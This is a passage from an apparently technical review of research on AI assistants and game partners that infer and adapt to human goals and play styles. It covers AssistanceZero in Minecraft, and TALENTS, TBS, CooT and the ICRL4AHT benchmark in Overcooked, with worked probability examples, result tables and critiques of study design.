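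AssistanceZero had two advantages in this test. It had trained for millions of steps with the same piKL builder, so only the houses were new. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine episodes of expert help to imitate, though the researchers tested 540 combinations of training settings to get the most out of them.

### The study with real people

Each of the sixteen people in the human study had a different test house, which they built once for practice and then four more times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the fine-tuned assistant, and with an expert human helper. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, neither the AI assistants nor the human helper had seen the houses before.

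Every participant tried every condition, so differences in skill between players could not favour one assistant. People get quicker at a house they have already built, so the researchers balanced the order with a Latin square, in which each condition comes first, second, third and fourth equally often. Participants didn't know which assistant they had, or whether the assistants differed.

On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the human expert's helpfulness at 4.0 (±0.5), AssistanceZero's at 3.1 (±0.4) and the fine-tuned assistant's at 1.7 (±0.3), with 90 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. AssistanceZero's rating was about 60 per cent of the way from the fine-tuned assistant's to the expert's. Participants also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone, on a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level.

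These results matter more than the simulated ones because they show that an assistant trained with a program based on five people can help real players. But each participant built a house with AssistanceZero only once, so the study can't show whether a second attempt together would have gone better.

### What one broken block can reveal

In one video from the study, the assistant has built the stone walls of a house one block too high. The person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then helps break the rest. Participants were impressed when the assistant removed several wrong blocks after they had broken one or two.

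The broken block shows directly only that the person didn't want a block in that place. Before the assistant removes its neighbours, it has to consider other explanations. Suppose there are ten blocks in the top row of a wall, and three possible plans:

- The top row belongs there (probability 0.695).
- The whole top row is a mistake (0.30).
- The plan has a one-block gap exactly where the person broke the block (0.005).

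Say that someone who sees a mistake in this wall has a 20 per cent chance of fixing it next and picks a wrong block at random. The chance of breaking this particular block is then 0.02 if the whole row is wrong and 0.2 if only this block is wrong. If the row is right, the person might still break it by a slip, with a chance of 0.001. The probability that the whole row is wrong becomes

(0.30 × 0.02) / (0.30 × 0.02 + 0.005 × 0.2 + 0.695 × 0.001) ≈ 0.78

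Breaking another block in the row now has an expected reward of 2 × 0.78 − 1 = 0.56, so the assistant should start clearing the row. If such gaps were ten times as common, and a correct full row correspondingly less likely, the probability would be about 0.36 instead of 0.78, and the assistant should wait. A second broken block in the same row would then raise the probability to about 0.93.

AssistanceZero doesn't do this calculation. Its house prediction gives a separate probability for each place, so it can't represent that ten blocks belong together. That connection has to come from the network's weights, which can learn from the training houses that the tops of walls are usually level. The network's layers combine information from neighbouring places, so changing one block can alter the predictions for the whole row. The dish robot's one-hot codes gave it no such way to carry information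 from the blue bowl to the blue cup.

The evidence for this behaviour is mainly a video and participants' comments, so it isn't clear how often the assistant draws the right conclusion from a correction or how often it removes blocks the person wanted.

### Corrections as work and as hints

Laidlaw and colleagues also credit the assistant with understanding pragmatic communication, which means interpreting an action as a deliberate hint. The wall example doesn't require this, because breaking a wrong block earns a point even when nobody is watching. The assistant can learn from the action by treating it as ordinary work. The piKL builder also planned as if the assistant would do nothing, so its search never chose an action to teach the assistant. Any hints it gave must have come from its imitation model, which had learned partly from people working with a helper.

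*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses an example to show what interpreting actions as hints can add. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. The intended shape needs either both new blocks at the side or, if it is the mixed shape, one at the side and one on top. The person puts a block at the side.

A robot that treats this as ordinary work assumes that someone who wants both blocks at the side would always do this, while someone who wants the mixed shape would do it half the time. If b was the probability of the side shape beforehand, it is now

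b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, this is one third, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. The person could not have prevented this, because putting their own block on top would also have been wrong.

A pragmatic robot assumes that the person chose with the robot's reaction in mind. Someone who wanted the mixed shape would have put their block on top, because a block there fits only the mixed shape. The robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean that the person wants the side shape. If the person is perfectly rational and reasons this way, the probability of the side shape rises to 1.

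The pragmatic robot does worse than the ordinary one if people don't follow this code. With b = 0.2, 80 per cent of people want the mixed shape. If half of them put their block at the side without meaning anything by it, the pragmatic robot builds the wrong shape for 40 per cent of people. The ordinary robot fails only the 20 per cent who want the side shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the pragmatic robot still gives people more control, because they can get either shape whatever the robot's initial belief. But people would have to discover the code to use that control.

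### What the comparisons isolate

The Minecraft study compares whole training methods. AssistanceZero and the fine-tuned assistant differ in algorithm, training partner and amount of practice, as well as in how well they respond to the person. Comparing the same trained assistant with and without the person's history would isolate the effect of adaptation. The scores also cover whole episodes, so the 26 per cent includes both work that any sensible helper could do, such as digging out a foundation, and work that depends on this person's plan.

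The test houses were new, but they came from the same collection as the training houses. A habit learned from that collection, such as making walls level, will usually be right for another house from it, but could mislead the assistant when someone wants a ruined tower with an uneven top. The study therefore shows that AssistanceZero can infer the plan for a new house when it has trained on similar ones.

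The blueprint also gave each participant a complete plan that never changed. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the assumption of a fixed goal fails when people work out what they want along the way. Someone shopping for a cake may decide on vanilla, then ask for no dairy, then choose a brand. Its method replaces the single hidden preference with a set of goals in ordinary language that can grow or shrink during the conversation. Exact inference over such an open set is impossible in practice, so the method relies on a language model's judgements and is not guaranteed to find the best action.

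AssistanceZero also carries nothing over from one house to the next. The company Gensyn built a version called BlockAssist that did. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* says the system used the recording of each finished episode to train an updated assistant. It could therefore infer the plan while the player built a house and update its parameters between houses. *BlockAssist (Paused)* says that this training ran on the player's own machine and that Gensyn has since discontinued the project. Neither description reports whether the updated assistants helped their players more.

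## A partner that identifies the player's style during a round

AssistanceZero has to infer a whole building plan in every episode. A system has much less to infer if it learns a few types of partner beforehand and then only has to identify which type it is working with. TALENTS (Team Adaptation via LatEnt No-regreT Strategies) does this in a two-player cooking game.

### A kitchen for two

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) turned the video game Overcooked into a test of how well AI agents work with people. Two players share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points. Both players know the goal, so the agent only has to find out how its partner likes to play, such as whether they prefer to fetch onions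 or serve soup.

Carroll and colleagues chose a cooperative game because wrong expectations about the other player do more harm there. In a competitive game, an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. In one of their cooperative examples, the agent makes a move that will earn 8 points if its partner also makes the best move, but the partner makes a mistake and the team gets 1 point, the worst possible result. In the kitchen game, agents that had trained with copies of themselves did very well together but much worse with a model of human play. Agents that trained with such a model did better with real people in most layouts, and the gains seemed to come from adapting to the person.

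Overcooked has a weakness as a test of adaptation, however, because an agent can score higher with new partners without getting any better at recognizing how they play. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately. In a layout called Counter Circuit, the agents averaged 163 points with copies of themselves and 59 with each other. The researchers then started each agent's training episodes from situations that had come up when different agents played together. The agents still trained only with copies of themselves, but their average score with each other rose to 140. Much of their trouble with new partners therefore came from unfamiliar situations.

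### From recorded games to styles

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduced TALENTS in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, and *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes it more fully. Their kitchen is harder than the original, with two recipes, three cooking stations, orders that expire, and a bonus for fast deliveries.

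TALENTS starts with a population of artificial players. In one such population, each player gets extra reward or a penalty for certain habits, such as washing plates or chopping ingredients. Like PALM, the care-robot system, TALENTS has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses 50 steps of a player's recorded game into eight numbers, and the decoder uses those numbers and the current situation to predict the player's next 50 actions.

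Players who behave alike are close together in this eight-dimensional space. TALENTS divides the space into clusters with k-means, a standard method for grouping nearby points, and treats each cluster as a style. It chooses the number of clusters based on how cleanly they separate, which gave 11 styles in one kitchen.

Given eight numbers from a cluster, the decoder can also play the game as a partner with that cluster's style. TALENTS trains one cooperating agent with these generated partners, picking a style for each episode and telling the agent which one it is. The agent's network scores every available action, and a list of adjustments for the current style raises some scores and lowers others. For example, with a partner who likes washing plates, the adjustments could steer the agent towards the pots.

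### Weighing the styles during play

Nobody tells the agent the style of a new partner, so it keeps a weight w for each of the K styles, starting at 1/K. After each action by the partner, the decoder gives p, the probability that a player of each style would have taken that action. The agent updates the weights in two steps:

v = w × p^η / (sum of w × p^η over all styles)

new w = (1 − α) × v + α / K

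The first step moves weight towards the styles that predicted the action well. If the learning rate η is 1, this step is Bayes' rule, as in the dishwasher example, and a smaller η makes each observation count for less. The second step takes a fraction α of every style's weight and divides the total equally among all the styles. The agent then plays as it learned to play with the highest-weighted style.

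This method is called *fixed share* and comes from *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998). The "experts" can be any competing predictors, and here they are the styles.

Suppose there are three styles: cooks, washers and servers. Players do their favourite job 60 per cent of the time and each of the other two jobs 20 per cent of the time. With η = 1 and α = 0.1, the weights change like this:

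| Partner's action | Cook | Washer | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Loads a pot | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Loads a pot | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Washes a plate | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Loads a pot | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

For the second action, the cook's weight becomes 0.573 × 0.6 = 0.344, and each of the other two becomes 0.213 × 0.2 = 0.043. Dividing 0.344 by the total of all three gives 0.80, and sharing lowers this to 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1/3 ≈ 0.75. The washed plate lowers the cook's weight, but it is still the largest, so the agent keeps playing as it would with a cook.

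### When the player changes style

Suppose the partner loads pots ten times in a row and then only washes plates. Without sharing, each loaded pot triples the cook's weight relative to the washer's, so after ten pots the ratio is 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. Each washed plate divides the ratio by three, so the washer's weight exceeds the cook's only after the eleventh plate. After 100 pots, this would take 101 plates.

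With sharing, no weight can fall below 0.1/3, or about 0.033. After ten pots, the cook's weight is about 0.90 and the washer's is 0.05. The washer's weight then becomes the largest after the third plate, and it would still take only three plates after 100 pots.

The researchers tested this by replacing the artificial partner with one that had different habits halfway through a round of 2,400 steps. The version of TALENTS without sharing failed to identify the new partner and scored lower in the second half than the version with sharing. Without sharing, if each step after the change is as informative as each step before it, the evidence for the new style equals the evidence for the old one only when the round ends. This comparison is the most direct evidence that TALENTS benefits from adapting during a round, because the two versions differ only in how they update the weights.

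The theory behind fixed share also gives a guarantee about *tracking regret*, which compares the system's prediction errors with those of the best sequence of styles, chosen in hindsight and allowed to change a limited number of times. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, proved that for errors between 0 and 1, T steps and m changes of style,

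tracking regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8 + (m/η) ln(K/α) + ((T − 1 − m)/η) ln(1/(1 − α))

With 11 styles, one change in 2,400 steps, η = 0.2 and α = 1/2,400, the limit is about 128, or 0.05 per step. TALENTS also uses η = 0.2, but it sets α to 0.4. The last term then exceeds 6,000, while a system that was completely wrong at every step would lose only 2,400. The formula therefore provides no guarantee at these settings, though the system can still work well in practice.

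Such a large α also makes TALENTS discount older observations quickly. When the weights are nearly equal, an observation from five steps ago counts for about 8 per cent (0.6⁵) as much as the latest one. The system may therefore respond more to what the partner is doing at the moment than to a lasting style. That could be useful in a kitchen, where the best action often depends on the job the partner has just started.

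### Scores with artificial partners

The researchers tested TALENTS with 12 held-out artificial players in four layouts. They compared it with a fixed policy trained to do well on average across the population, and with GAMMA, an earlier method. GAMMA also trains its agent with partners generated by a learned model, but it doesn't sort them into styles. The researchers repeated the test with three training populations, and the table gives the average scores.

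| Layout | TALENTS | GAMMA | Fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 758 | 624 | 445 |
| Hallway | 640 | 542 | 420 |
| Ring | 604 | 384 | 422 |
| Forced Coordination | 42 | 39 | 62 |

TALENTS did best in three layouts. The comparison with GAMMA is more informative because generated partners expose both agents to a wide range of situations. This reduces the problem that Gessler and colleagues found.

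TALENTS's lead over the fixed policy depends heavily on the training population. In Ring, the fixed policy scored 289 and 336 after training with two of the populations. After training with the third, whose players had varied habits like those of the test partners, it scored 640 without explicitly identifying styles, about the same as TALENTS at 648.

The researchers also varied the number of clusters. The agent scored 651 with one cluster, which gives it no styles to choose between, and 866 with 11, the number the system had selected automatically. This suggests that identifying the style can add about a third to the score, but the score did not rise steadily with the number of clusters. It was 620 with 4 clusters, 741 with 8, and 649 with 16. Changing the number of clusters also changes the partners the agent trains with, so the gain may not come entirely from adaptation.

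A preliminary comparison included two more methods alongside TALENTS, which averaged 606. E3T, which trains with a noisy copy of itself and predicts what its partner will do, averaged 549. PACE, which adapts by reading its history with a partner and is better suited to doing so over several rounds, scored 313.

### A kitchen where the fixed policy won

In Forced Coordination, neither player can make and serve a soup alone, so each has to pass things to the other. The fixed policy did better than TALENTS with all three populations. The researchers think this is because TALENTS trains with many weak or uncooperative partners. In the other kitchens, a good player can earn points despite a poor partner, but here a poor partner can stop the team from earning anything, which leaves the agent little reward to learn from. TALENTS made this worse by choosing difficult partners more often during training.

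If this explanation is right, TALENTS lost because its agent was less skilled at the task, and identifying partners perfectly wouldn't have fixed that. There is also less to identify about a partner in this kitchen, because its layout largely determines who does what.

### Four minutes with a real person

The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each person played three four-minute rounds in one of three kitchens (Open, Hallway or Forced Coordination), with TALENTS, GAMMA and the fixed policy as partners in random order. The researchers slowed the agents to human speed because people took only three or four actions per second in a game that allows ten. After each round, participants used seven-point scales to rate their workload, the team's fluency and coordination, their trust in the partner, and their satisfaction.

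Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents, and participants rated it significantly higher than the fixed policy for fluency and trust. None of the agents had trained on human play, so the result shows that styles learned from artificial players can be useful with real people.

The analysis covers fewer people than the headline number because the researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. The degrees of freedom in their statistical tests imply that about 86 people remained for the scores and 64 for the ratings. Like the Minecraft study, this one compared complete systems that had trained in different ways, so it can't show how much of the gain came from adaptation.

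Agents still have plenty of room for improvement. Benjamin Li's thesis, *From Following to Leading* (2026), presents ChefBench, a harder version of Overcooked in which players use a much wider range of strategies. Tests on ChefBench showed a substantial and persistent performance gap between human and agent teams.

### A player who fits no style

TALENTS can recognize only styles that resemble its training data. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent trained with a varied population, but without TALENTS's style weights, still adds onions to the pot, which makes the soup worthless. If TALENTS had no style like this player's, its weights could only select the nearest one.

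The weights also don't show how poorly the styles match a player. Suppose three styles assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to one player's action, and 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01 to another's. The update produces the same weights in both cases because it uses only the ratios between the probabilities. The agent would rely equally on the leading style with both players, even though that style rarely predicts what the second player does.

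A system could detect this by tracking the probabilities themselves. If even the best style kept predicting badly, the agent could switch to a cautious general policy or start learning a new style. TALENTS does neither. The researchers argue that with a truly new partner, TALENTS will do no worse than the best response to the closest known style. But the regret guarantee covers predictions, and the style that best predicts a player's movements may not lead to the most useful help. For example, a player who avoids onions may move around the kitchen much like one who uses them.

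### Choosing a specialist by predicting intentions

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) groups partners by which teammates they work well with. Its system, TBS (Theory of Mind-based Best Response Selection), starts with pairs of agents that have trained together. It measures the similarity of two pairs by swapping their members and dividing the mixed pairs' total score by the original pairs' total. If each original pair scores 200 and each mixed pair scores 50, the similarity is 100/400, or 0.25.

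This grouping suits a helper better because it can sort players by the help they need, regardless of how similarly they move. TBS then trains a separate specialist policy for each group, whereas TALENTS adjusts a single policy.

"Theory of mind" usually means inferring what others believe and intend. In TBS, it means predicting the partner's next high-level action, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup. TBS trains a separate network to make these predictions for each group, and a general network on all the groups. It begins a round with a random specialist because it has no evidence yet. As the round continues, it finds the group network whose predictions have been closest to the general network's, and uses that group's specialist. TALENTS instead compares each style's predictions directly with what the partner did.

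Ni and colleagues tested TBS with artificial partners in seven layouts of the original onion-soup game. TBS matched or beat a single policy trained with the whole population in six layouts when the agents could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it. In the Counter Circuit layout, TBS improved more than the single policy as the training population grew from 5 to 75. This supports their view that a single policy tends to learn behaviour that works only tolerably with everyone.

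TBS normally adds up evidence from the whole round. When the researchers limited it to recent steps, longer memories generally gave better scores. TALENTS has a short memory, but this result doesn't show that it forgets too quickly, because the two systems were tested differently. Ni and colleagues didn't swap partners during a round, and they note that a shorter memory would make TBS more flexible with a partner who changes strategy.

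## Game partners that adapt from past rounds

TALENTS and TBS begin every round with no information about their partner, and both choose from styles or specialists they learned beforehand. A system could instead use a transformer to choose its actions based on a record of earlier rounds with the same partner. Two studies from 2026 tested this idea in versions of Overcooked. One system, CooT, improved over roughly its first 15 rounds with an unfamiliar partner. But in the ICRL4AHT benchmark, two closely related methods showed no clear improvement over 100 rounds and sometimes scored lower than a player choosing actions at random.

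### Learning from best responses

In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained their Coordination Transformer on recorded play between pairs of artificial players. One player in each pair has a hidden preference. Besides the usual points for serving soup, it may gain 10 points or lose 20 each time it picks up an onion, or gain a little for standing still. The other player has trained with it long enough to become its best response.

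Each training example has three parts:

- a history of five rounds that the pair played together
- a current state of the kitchen
- the action that the best response would take in that state

CooT takes the first two parts as input and assigns a probability to each possible action. Training reduces cross entropy, the measure of prediction error used for the Minecraft builders, so CooT learns to give the best-response action a high probability. Each layout has 315,000 training examples, from 36 pairs with 125 histories per pair and 70 states per history.

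Suppose a soup is nearly ready and nobody is holding a plate. The best response is to fetch one if the partner avoids plates, but it may be to get another onion if the partner likes fetching plates. The state is the same in both cases, so CooT can find the right action only by using the history.

The current state is sampled separately instead of continuing from the last recorded round. If it did continue, a player who had taken three steps towards the plates would probably take a fourth, so CooT could often predict the action by extending the movement and would learn little about the partner.

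However, the paper describes this draw in two ways. In the main text, the state comes from the whole collection of recorded play, but in the printed algorithm it comes from the history itself. The history would then already contain the state and the action the best response took there, so CooT could sometimes copy that action without inferring anything about the partner.

CooT starts with an empty history for each new partner. After each round, it adds a complete record of that round, keeping only the five most recent. Its parameters never change. CooT also receives the last few states of the current round, so it can respond a little during play, but most of what it learns about a partner can't affect its play until the next round. It therefore adapts mainly between rounds, while TALENTS adapts within them.

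### Fifty rounds with each partner

Wang, Chuang and colleagues tested CooT with a procedure from *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit for testing agents with unfamiliar partners. In each of five kitchen layouts, CooT played 50 consecutive rounds with each of 10 held-out partners, or 15 partners in the layout with several recipes.

The procedure measures *best-response proximity*:

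best-response proximity = agent's score with a partner / best response's score with the same partner

If the best response scores 100 points with one partner and 40 with another, an agent that scores 50 and 30 has proximities of 0.5 and 0.75. The agent scores fewer points with the second partner but comes closer to the best response's score. Adaptation regret compares the same two scores by subtracting instead of dividing. The ratio can exceed 1 because the best response is a trained agent and may not be perfect. Wang, Chuang and colleagues left out partners with whom the best response scored nothing.

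The strongest fixed method in their comparison was HSP, from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. HSP trains one policy with a population of partners who have hidden preferences. The table also includes a fine-tuned version of HSP and a simple network that imitated best responses using only the current state. The figures are average points per round.

| Layout | CooT | HSP | HSP, fine-tuned | Imitation without history |
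|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 38.3 | 41.1 | 41.3 | 26.2 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 46.0 | 29.4 | 29.2 | 9.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 28.3 | 21.4 | 21.7 | 10.8 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 129.5 | 134.0 | 133.6 | 108.8 |
| Bothway Coordination | 101.9 | 55.0 | 55.8 | 99.0 |
| Average | 68.8 | 56.2 | 56.3 | 50.8 |

CooT's average best-response proximity was 0.57, compared with 0.44 for HSP. CooT did not win in Coordination Ring or Asymmetric Advantages, but in both it trailed by less than the variation between training runs. In Asymmetric Advantages, each player has a largely separate work area, so knowing the partner helps less. In Coordination Ring, the researchers repeated the test with two more sets of partners. CooT and HSP were level with one set, and CooT was ahead with the other, 47.3 to 36.1, but its scores varied widely between training runs.

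CooT's average lead over HSP overstates the benefit of adaptation, because about three quarters of it comes from one layout, Bothway Coordination. In that layout, imitation without history scored almost as well as CooT, so an agent could do well without learning anything about its partner. In the other four layouts, CooT averaged 60.5 points and HSP averaged 56.5.

Tracking the same CooT model as its history fills up gives better evidence. In a separate test in Coordination Ring, it scored 29.6 points in the first round and about 42 per round over the next four. Its parameters and partners stayed the same, so the added history probably caused the improvement. In Counter Circuit, it scored about 21 points per round over the first five rounds and 24 over the next five. Averaged over all five layouts, CooT improved within the first 15 rounds and then held steady.

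CooT can improve for 15 rounds even though it remembers only the last five, possibly because the quality of its history improves. In training, every history showed skilled best-response play, but the first rounds with a new partner show CooT's own clumsier play. As better rounds replace worse ones, the history looks more like the ones CooT learned from.

Wang, Chuang and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that average regret per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds of history. The result can't explain continuing improvement in CooT, because K never exceeds five.

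### A better start or better adaptation?

Comparing CooT with GAMMA helps to separate CooT's first guess from its adaptation. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced GAMMA, which was also compared with TALENTS. GAMMA generates training partners, including some whose behaviour falls between that of the recorded players.

In Coordination Ring, GAMMA scored 29.8 points in the first round and CooT scored 29.6, so CooT's later scores there show what adaptation can add when both start about equally well. In Counter Circuit, GAMMA scored 9.6 points in the first round and CooT scored 21.3, so CooT had most of its advantage in that kitchen before it had any history with the partner.

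GAMMA's low score in Counter Circuit may not hold for real people, who adapt to the agent, unlike CooT's test partners. Liang and colleagues tested GAMMA with 80 people in 60-second rounds. In a harder version of Counter Circuit with two kinds of soup, teams scored 88 points with GAMMA and 64 with an agent trained directly on the same artificial players.

### Why fine-tuning failed

The fine-tuned version of HSP kept training while it played with each new partner, but its average score rose only from 56.2 to 56.3. In a separate test with nine partners in Coordination Ring, very small updates left the average at 29 to 30 points, and the largest reported updates lowered it to 22.1. Updating only the last part of the network, which chooses the action, worked no better.

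In fifty rounds of 200 steps, the agent gets 10,000 steps with a partner, a thousandth of the 10 million HSP used in this stage of its original training. Feedback is also sparse, since at 41 points per round and 20 points per soup, the team delivers about two soups a round, or roughly 100 in the whole test. Each reward arrives after a long series of moves by both players, so the agent has to work out which of its own moves helped.

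The dish robot and PALM, the care-robot system, had much clearer feedback to learn from. Fine-tuning failed here, which is evidence against learning a partner's habits from a few dozen rounds of soup deliveries, but it doesn't rule out parameter updates that use better feedback.

Reading earlier rounds didn't always help either. When the researchers added an encoder to HSP that compressed recent rounds into a short summary, HSP's average fell to 40.2. PACE, which also tries to identify the partner from such a summary, scored 36.0. Wang, Chuang and colleagues suspect that the summaries lose the details that matter for teamwork. They tried seven settings for the HSP encoder, but even the one that did best in Coordination Ring did worse overall.

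The researchers also tested PLASTIC, an older method that updates the probability that it is playing with each partner on a fixed list, then plays the matching best response. It scored 19.4 in Coordination Ring, about half of CooT's 38.3. TALENTS also keeps weights over known types of partner, but they didn't test it.

### When the partner changes

Wang, Chuang and colleagues tested how quickly CooT recovered when its partner in Coordination Ring was switched without warning after several rounds. They used one partner that tended to keep moving, one that tended to stand still, and one that avoided plates. They counted the rounds CooT needed to reach its normal score with the new partner.

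| Partners | Recovery after switching from first to second | Recovery after switching back |
|---|---|---|
| Active, still | 6 rounds | 5 rounds |
| Active, avoids plates | 6 rounds | 2 rounds |
| Still, avoids plates | 2 rounds | 1 round |

CooT took an average of 3.67 rounds to recover after a partner switch. After five rounds with the new partner, CooT's history contains nothing about the old one, so it could recover in five or six rounds just because the old rounds had dropped out. The three recoveries in one or two rounds are more impressive because most of the history still came from the old partner. But the researchers didn't report how far the score fell after each switch, and a small fall is easy to recover from. They also didn't test the other systems on the same switches.

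A longer history takes longer to clear after the partner changes, and it may lower scores even when the partner stays the same. In Coordination Ring, CooT scored 33.9 points with one round of history, 34.4 with three, 41.1 with five and 36.0 with seven. The researchers attribute the drop at seven rounds to outdated information. Their test partners have fixed policies, so the preferences shown in old rounds were still correct. But CooT's own play had changed, which changed the situations its partner had to react to.

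Another possibility is that the network, with only four layers, is too small to handle 1,400 steps of history well. The five-point drop is also not much larger than the usual variation between training runs in this layout, so the evidence that long histories hurt performance is weak.

The order of events within a round seems to matter more. When the researchers shuffled every step of the training histories, the score fell from 37.5 to 29.4. When they shuffled blocks of 20 steps but kept the order within each block, the score was 38.3. Twenty steps are enough to show a partner carrying an onion to a pot, a sequence that is lost when every step is shuffled.

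### Eight rounds in a row with real people

Wang, Chuang and colleagues then asked 36 people to play eight consecutive rounds of about 40 seconds with each of four agents, in random order and without knowing which agent was which. This design suited CooT, the only one of the four that could carry information from one round to the next. The rounds took place in the Coordination Ring kitchen, where CooT had not beaten HSP with artificial partners.

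| Agent | Points per round | Collaboration rating | Adaptivity rating | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 people |
| MEP | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 people |
| Imitation without history | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 people |
| HSP | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 people |

MEP is another fixed policy trained with a varied population. Half the participants preferred CooT to all the others, which is good evidence that people liked playing with it. However, the margins of error for the scores of CooT (±9.5) and MEP (±5.1) overlap.

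It is much less clear that people liked CooT because it adapted. Its adaptivity rating was only 0.2 above MEP's. Participants also wrote 36 comments about each of the four agents, and the researchers sorted these with a language model and checked the results by hand. Nine comments about CooT mentioned adaptation, compared with five for HSP, four for MEP and three for the imitation agent. CooT also received slightly more negative comments than MEP, 13 to 11.

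The three comments about the imitation agent show how unreliable such impressions can be. One participant wrote that it "acts stupid at first but learns very fast", though it had no memory. The participant may have been learning instead. Comparing the agents' scores in each of the eight rounds would have given better evidence of adaptation, but the paper gives only averages.

### A benchmark where history did not help

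In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) built ICRL4AHT to test whether methods that use their history to adapt in single-player tasks also work with unfamiliar teammates. They used OvercookedV2, in which players see only part of the kitchen and the required recipe changes after each correct delivery.

The first method Jing and colleagues tested was *algorithm distillation* (AD). They trained new agents with each of 80 artificial teammates and recorded every round as the agents went from clumsy to skilled. AD learns from these recordings to predict an agent's next action. If it also learns how the agents improved, it should improve in the same way with a new teammate.

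The second method, the *decision-pretrained transformer* (DPT), learns to predict what the fully trained agent would do in the current situation, given a history with the same teammate. CooT is based on DPT, so CooT's success makes the benchmark results more surprising.

All the training teammates had learned by reinforcement learning, while the test partners followed handwritten scripts. The scripts came in four families, with five versions of each:

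- players that check the recipe and try to follow it
- players that keep mostly to their own part of the kitchen
- players that specialize in one stage of the work, such as fetching ingredients
- players that choose whichever job seems most useful at the moment

Each method played 100 rounds with every partner. The table shows the average points per round in six layouts used in training and two new ones.

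| Layouts | AD | DPT | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| New | 2.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

Across the eight layouts, AD scored below random play in 12 of the 32 combinations of layout and partner family, and DPT did so in 7. In the familiar layouts, nearly all of these failures occurred in "test wide", where AD averaged −7.9, DPT −15.9 and random play 0. In the other five familiar layouts, AD and DPT did at least as well as random play on average. The poor overall result therefore depends heavily on "test wide" and the new layouts.

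Jing and colleagues also compared the last 20 rounds with the first 20 and found little gain on average. But many of these scores had almost no room to rise. In four of the familiar layouts, both methods scored exactly 40 with the most capable partners. Random play with those partners already scored between 35 and 40, so the partners were doing nearly all the work.

In the same four layouts, both methods scored 0 with the first two families. A good teammate might have earned much more, but the study doesn't include a best response to each scripted partner, so we can't calculate best-response proximity. Some partners in the second family may have been nearly impossible to help, since that family can include players that block narrow passages or pick things up without using them.

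The researchers tried several changes to see what was holding the methods back:

- **Showing the partner's actions.** In "test wide", this raised AD's average from −7.9 to −3.6 and DPT's from −15.9 to −11.8. In the new layouts, AD's average fell from 2.6 to −0.5.
- **Longer histories.** Extending the history from 500 to 2,000 steps raised DPT's score in "test wide" from −15.9 to −8.7 but slightly lowered AD's. Histories of up to 10,000 steps didn't solve the problem in the hardest settings.
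- **Larger networks and more training.** Both methods improved modestly with familiar layouts, but their learning curves stayed flat.
- **Other designs.** A version of AD with a recurrent memory scored about the same as the original. So did AMAGO, which learned from the same recordings by maximizing reward instead of copying actions.

### Checking the differences one at a time

The two studies differ in at least five ways that could matter.

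| | CooT study | ICRL4AHT |
|---|---|---|
| Test partners | Trained with hidden preferences, like many of the training partners | Scripted, while training partners had learned by reinforcement learning |
| Player's view | Whole kitchen | 5 × 5 squares around the player |
| Penalty for a wrong soup | 10 points, in one layout | 20 points |
| Training recordings | Complete rounds, mostly of skilled play | First 100 of 400 steps in each round, as an agent learned |
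| Methods | CooT, based on DPT | AD, DPT and variants |

Less familiar partners lowered the benchmark scores somewhat, and penalties explain how a trained agent could do worse than random play. Neither explains why the methods failed to improve over time. The restricted view and the training recordings could both be responsible, but no experiment has isolated the effect of either.

**Test partners.** Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that a test is less reliable when its partners are produced in the same way as the training partners, because the two groups will be alike. CooT's test is open to this criticism. But when Wang, Chuang and colleagues paired best responses to the training partners with the test partners, they did badly, so CooT could not have succeeded just by memorizing those responses. Tests with this type of partner also seem to indicate how well methods work with people. When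 Wang, Zhang and colleagues used similar partners to rank five methods in two layouts, the rankings closely matched those from tests with people.

The scripted partners in ICRL4AHT were a bigger change from the training teammates, typically choosing a different action more than half the time. To see how much this mattered, Jing and colleagues also tested AD and DPT with held-out teammates trained by reinforcement learning. Scores were moderately better, but the methods still improved little from round to round. Unfamiliar partners therefore explain part of the low scores but little of the lack of adaptation.

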